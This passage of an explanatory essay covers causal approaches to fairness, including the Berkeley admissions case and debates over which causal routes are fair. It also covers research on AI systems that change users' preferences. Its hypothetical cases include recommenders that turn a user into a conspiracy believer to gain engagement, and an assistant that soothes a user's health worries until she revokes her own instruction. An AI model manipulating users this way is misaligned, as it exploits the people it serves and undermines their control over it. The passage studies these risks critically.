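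Researchers have defended more than one of these verdicts. Under the definition in *Counterfactual Fairness* (2017), sex may not affect the decision by any route, although an appendix allows for exceptions such as choice of department. Chiappa and Gillam (2018) say that the effect through department "is not unfair". In *A Causal Bayesian Networks Viewpoint on Fairness*, Chiappa and Isaac (2019) say that this effect could be fair or unfair. Rejecting more women because of the departments they choose may be fair with respect to the college's responsibility, but unfair with respect to society's if women avoid some departments because people have discouraged them. And if the college lowers admission rates in the departments women prefer, the arrow from department to admission is unfair. Chiappa and Isaac say that deciding whether an effect is fair takes careful ethical and sociological thought,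 and that a dataset alone may not be enough.

Causal graphs are still useful to people who disagree about the verdict, because raw admission or hiring rates can mislead everyone. In an invented example from Nabi and Shpitser, employers penalize criminal convictions, but this doesn't show in the raw hiring rates because men are much more likely than women to have a conviction and employers also prefer men. Employers hire 6.0% of applicants with a conviction and 5.2% of those without one. If convictions were assigned at random, employers would hire 3.5% of the people with one and 12.5% of the rest.

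The law partly settles which causal routes to forbid. Nabi and Shpitser quote an American appeals court, which in 1996 asked whether an employer would have acted in the same way if the employee had been of a different race or sex "and everything else had been the same". They interpret this as a question about the direct route, such as what the employer would have decided about a man with this woman's qualifications. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann consider that kind of reading incomplete at best, because federal law also forbids employers to use sex as one "motivating factor" among several. Nabi and Shpitser call the choice of which indirect routes to forbid a "domain specific issue". Rejecting applicants who fail a fitness test may be fair for a construction job but not for an accounting job, even if the test affects men and women in the same way in both cases. Later methods, such as the one in *Fair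 Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024), still require someone to list the forbidden routes.

In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017) make this judgement part of a definition. A *resolving variable* is one that sex or race influences "in a manner that we accept as non-discriminatory". A decision is suspect if some causal path from sex or race to it bypasses every resolving variable. They prove that even after somebody has chosen the resolving variables, no statistical test of the data can always detect whether the best predictor is suspect, because two different causal graphs can produce identical data.

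*Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* distinguishes two attitudes to causal routes that nobody has examined. A *skeptic* objects to every route unless a resolving variable justifies it. A *benevolent* modeller accepts every route unless it passes through a *proxy*, such as a person's name, that has been marked as off limits. Path-specific objectives for agents follow the benevolent pattern, because every effect counts unless it passes through the delicate state. If a designer forgets to mark something as delicate, the agent can still benefit from influencing it. MONA is closer to the skeptical pattern, because an action's later effects count only to the extent that the overseer approves of the action.

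Agreeing on which routes are fair wouldn't settle what happened at Berkeley. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (2025) reports that no earlier work had definitively answered that question while allowing for unrecorded factors, such as an applicant's aptitude, that might affect both the choice of department and the admission decision.

### Can we separate sex from its effects?

Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object to the graph itself. Blocking one route while keeping another assumes that each arrow is a separate mechanism, which we can change while everything else stays the same. They argue that this assumption fails for sex. In their view, the fact that more men than women apply to mathematics departments is part of what it means to be a man or a woman in our society, so it helps to *constitute* sex as a social category and is not just an effect of sex.

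Hu and Kohler-Hausmann use religion to explain the difference. Suppose a graph has one arrow from "Catholic" to attending Mass on Sundays and another from "Catholic" to believing that the Pope is infallible. If an intervention made all Catholics go to a Jewish service on Saturdays instead, then according to the graph, being Catholic would still mean what it means today and would still lead to the same belief about the Pope. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann accept that a single Catholic can stop going to Mass and remain a Catholic, but they argue that the category would change if everybody did.

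Hu and Kohler-Hausmann also describe an admissions officer who rejects people with attached earlobes because a childhood bully had them. She treats these applicants badly, but this isn't like sex discrimination, because attached earlobes have no wider significance. They would have it if, for example, schools steered people with attached earlobes away from mathematics. The Berkeley graph shows patterns of that kind as indirect effects of sex. If we set them all to their male values to isolate the direct effect, we remove the facts that made the direct effect discriminatory. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers to begin with a different kind of diagram, one that shows what makes up a social category, and then debate which ways of acting on it are wrong.

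One reply is that we can test for discrimination without separating sex or race from its social meaning. In a well-known type of experiment, researchers send employers identical CVs under different names. This changes only the signal the employer receives, and the name keeps its usual associations. *Signal Manipulation and the Causal Analysis of Racial Discrimination* (Weinberger, 2023) develops this idea into a causal test compatible with the view that race is a social construction. According to Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), the predominant view among causal inference researchers is similar, and defines the effect of race as the effect of *perceived* race.

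*A New Paradigm for Counterfactual Reasoning in Fairness and Recourse* (2024) proposes *backtracking* counterfactuals in response. Roughly, these keep the causal laws fixed and describe what else would have had to be different for a person to belong to another group, so they don't require separate mechanisms.

Changing the signal works well for the direct route. It helps less with the choice of department, because changing an application form cannot show where women would apply if nobody thought of engineering as a male subject. Somebody also has to decide which signals count. A first name seems an obvious signal, but membership of a women's chess club or a career break after a birth is less obvious. Weinberger says that what counts as a signal for race is partly a sociological and normative matter.

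Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection can also apply to users' preferences. Being a football fan consists partly of watching football and knowing the players. Suppose a site's designers hold a user's fondness for football fixed while its recommender shows the user a match every evening for a year. By the end, it is hard to say what they are holding fixed. It might be better to protect something more distinct from watching football, such as how the user would like to spend their evenings.

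### Earlier and later preferences

Even if designers agree on what counts as a preference, they must still decide which version of it to use, because people's preferences change. Carroll and colleagues study this problem with a model in which a person's reward function, the numbers describing how much they like each outcome, can change over time and an AI system can influence it.

In their first example, the system can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing. Bob currently rates being shown them at −100, but seeing them turns him into a conspiracy theorist who rates them at 100. Suppose doing nothing is worth 0 to him either way, and the system makes three choices.

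| Preferences used to score each step | Always show conspiracy theories | Always do nothing | What the system does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | −300 | 0 | nothing |
| Bob's at that step | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 | 0 | shows them |
| Bob's at the end | 300 | 0 | shows them |

Carroll and colleagues find that recommenders trained to maximise engagement over time come closest to the second row, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. They compare the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings to the third row, because people rate an answer after it may have persuaded them.

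Designs that freeze a model of the user's original preferences follow the first row, which is less safe than it looks. Suppose Bob was already a conspiracy theorist when the designers recorded his preferences. The system would keep showing him conspiracy theories, and if he lost interest, it would try to revive his interest. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. Similarly, a therapy chatbot that learned a patient's preferences at the outset might encourage unhealthy patterns of thought that the patient would otherwise have come to question.

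Freezing a person's original preferences doesn't always stop the system from changing their actual ones. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would dislike the life if he had it. An assistant that serves his original ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though by then he rates every step at −10.

Parents, advertisers and earlier recommenders may have helped to create the original preferences, so these aren't neutral just because the system didn't create them. A designer who freezes them also lets the person who signed up decide for the same person ten years later. That is a value judgement, and it seems right for Bob as he first appeared but wrong for the patient. The designer can't avoid the judgement by studying the model more closely. Carroll and colleagues point out that the same influence can seem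 desirable if we change the story but keep the numbers. For example, the −100 could be a reluctant beginner's rating of a first exercise class, and the 100 their rating of later ones.

Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives in all. Besides the three in the table, they consider these:

- **Preferences without the system:** Score each step by the preferences the person would have had if the system had done nothing. They put Farquhar and colleagues' method in this group. The system gets no credit for helping someone to develop better preferences, and it may still push Derek into poetry.
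- **No influence allowed:** Serve the person's current preferences, but only with policies that leave the course of those preferences as it would have been, which often means doing nothing.
- **One step at a time:** Ignore the future entirely. The system may still choose clickbait, which pleases users now and costs it their trust later.
- **The right preferences:** Use one set of preferences that the designers believe to be correct. The designers then have to defend that belief.
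- **Unambiguous improvement:** Choose only among policies that every version of the person would find at least as good as inaction, including every version the system could bring about. Among these, pick one that no other policy improves on for one version without making another worse off.

Carroll and colleagues propose the last objective themselves. It is the only one of the eight that never leaves any version of the person worse off than if the system had done nothing, but it is very cautious. The original Bob objects to being shown any conspiracy theories, so the system can only do nothing. Carroll and colleagues suggest that when doing nothing is the only policy that passes, designers might ask whether to build the system at all.

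### Letting users decide how they change

Perhaps users should decide for themselves. Many people have preferences about their own preferences. A smoker may want to stop wanting cigarettes, and someone who finds opera dull may hope to learn to like it. Carroll and colleagues' model can represent such wishes only indirectly, through a person's ratings of what the system does. They suggest extending it so that people can also rate changes in their own preferences. This might capture which kinds of influence are legitimate.

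The panda site could try this by asking visitors on arrival whether they would like it to interest them in new subjects. If a visitor agreed, the recommender would count clicks due to a new fondness for pandas and show pandas, which average 2.0 clicks. If the visitor declined, the site would hold their opinion fixed and show cats, which average 0.97. The visitor's own choice would then be the reason for protecting a variable, and the site could protect different variables for different people.

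But a visitor who agrees is worth about one extra click to the site, so a recommender that controlled the wording or timing of the question would gain by influencing the answer. The designers would have to hold the answer fixed too, or have someone who doesn't benefit from clicks ask the question.

Preferences about change can also change. At first, Bob wants the system never to show him conspiracy theories, even if he comes to believe them. Once he believes them, he wants the system always to show them to him, even if he later stops believing. Asking Bob how he wants to change therefore produces two answers, and the designers still have to choose between them. They could ask him which answer to follow, but he would presumably pick the one he held at the time. They could also try to work out what he would want if he knew more and thought more clearly. But perhaps nobody ever reaches that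 state, and Carroll and colleagues expect that using such ideal preferences would require even more value judgements.

Users' answers may not identify which variable to protect either. Someone who says "show me new things, but don't manipulate me" leaves the designer to decide what counts as manipulation.

Even a much more specific instruction can be hard to apply. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice has health problems and tells her AI assistant to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later she tells it to ignore that instruction and order her some fast food. If she has since recovered, the second request seems a reasonable change of mind. But suppose the assistant had learned that it could satisfy her more easily by soothing her worries about her health than by encouraging her to eat well. It would then have helped cause the request that releases it from her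 original instruction. If this should affect whether the assistant obeys, we need to know what caused her to change her mind, and a causal model can help identify this.
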